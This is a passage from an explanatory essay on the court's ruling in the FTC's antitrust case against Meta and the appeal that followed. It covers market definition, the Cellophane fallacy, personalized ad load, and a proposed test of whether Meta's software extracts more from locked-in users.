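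The small share of friends' content also makes it unclear why people in that study would fear missing out on apps where they mostly watch strangers. Perhaps they fear missing the videos that everyone around them has seen. Network effects could then remain strong even as friends' posts disappear from the feed, because they would depend on what friends watch and talk about. Neither the trial evidence nor the students' answers show whether this is true.

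### The decision and the appeal

The court concluded that TikTok and YouTube belong in the same market as Facebook and Instagram. In that market, Meta has about 30% of the time people spend, far too little for a monopoly under American case law. If YouTube were excluded, Meta's share would be 54%, according to the FTC's expert. The court considered that too low as well, especially because the share seemed to be falling.

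The FTC had warned that evidence of switching can mislead. A monopolist raises its price until customers are on the verge of leaving, so at that price they will readily switch to poor substitutes. Lawyers call mistaking this for competition the Cellophane fallacy, after a case about the wrapping material. In the condition for staying, a platform that has already taken almost everything it can will have v + b(n) only just above W. Any further decline would then drive users to TikTok, and their switching would look like the result of healthy competition.

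The court replied that the fallacy could not explain which apps people turned to when Meta's disappeared, or why they turned to Meta's apps when TikTok disappeared. It also thought ads were too minor an annoyance to have distorted the evidence much. This is a good answer for advertising, but it applies less well to a recommender whose suggestions serve the platform at the user's expense, since nobody at the trial measured how much better a different recommender would have been for users. The court left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved but were still worse than they would be with more competition.

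The court required the FTC to prove that Meta has a monopoly now. It accepted that personal social networking may have been a separate market when the FTC sued in 2020, or when Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The decision therefore does not settle whether Meta could exploit its users after most of them had joined but before TikTok arrived.

On appeal, the FTC argues that the court should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the lawsuit began (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta defends the court's focus on the present and stresses how little of its feeds now comes from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In early October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

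The decision and the payment study are compatible. Most Americans who use one of these apps also use the others, so the companies compete for users' free time rather than for membership. A student may feel unable to leave Instagram and still spend the evening on TikTok. This competition pushes platforms to be entertaining, but it does much less to discourage them from being places that people would rather not have to visit. Bursztyn and colleagues likewise doubt that splitting the market among more platforms would by itself free people from the trap.

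### Who decides how many advertisements a user sees

Meta sets the ad load separately for each person. It knows how long they have used the app, how much they use it and how many friends they have, and it tracks whether ads make them use it less. The court found that Meta generally shows more ads to people who it predicts will react less. Meta therefore extracts more from users who tolerate more, much like the policy that researchers designed for Pandora's listeners. The court gave this little weight as evidence of monopoly, because cinemas and airlines also charge some customers more without being monopolies.

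The FTC went further and claimed that Meta exploits people who care most about their friends' posts, since they have no substitute. Meta's executives all testified that the company does not set the ad load on that basis. But the court acknowledged that such users might put up with more advertisements, and that Meta's algorithm might detect this and show them more. If so, the software would be extracting more from the people whom network effects tie most closely to the service, without anyone having intended it. This is the closest the court's opinion comes to the behaviour that Carvalho conjectured.

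The court rejected the claim that users who value their friends' posts see more advertisements, because parts of Facebook with more friends' content do not consistently carry more advertisements. Stories, for example, has the highest share of friends' content but a lower ad load than the main feed. But comparing features does not test the claim, because these users could see more advertisements than others in every part of the app and the averages for each feature would not show it. The FTC's expert admitted that he could not measure whether some users faced significantly worse terms.

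Even clear evidence that long-standing users see more ads would not show that the software had learned to exploit them. Managers made many of the decisions in the record. They chose, for example, to build up a new feature's audience before adding ads. According to an internal presentation, Meta's rule was to raise the ad load only when ad quality was improving. The software predicted how individuals would react, but people decided how to use the predictions, and they changed the products and the rules over the same years. The opinion does not describe the software's reward or its exact inputs, so an outsider cannot separate the software's effect from the effect of people's decisions.

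Meta could test whether its software has learned to show more advertisements to users who would find it harder to leave. It could start by comparing people of the same age who use Facebook equally often but have different numbers of active friends there. If those with more friends saw more advertisements in the same feed, engineers could remove friend counts and length of membership from the software's inputs for a random group of users and see whether the gap narrowed. They would also have to remove close substitutes for this information, including the record of how each person has reacted to advertisements. If the gap closed, it would be a learned response to lock-in, although in pursuit of a goal that managers had set.
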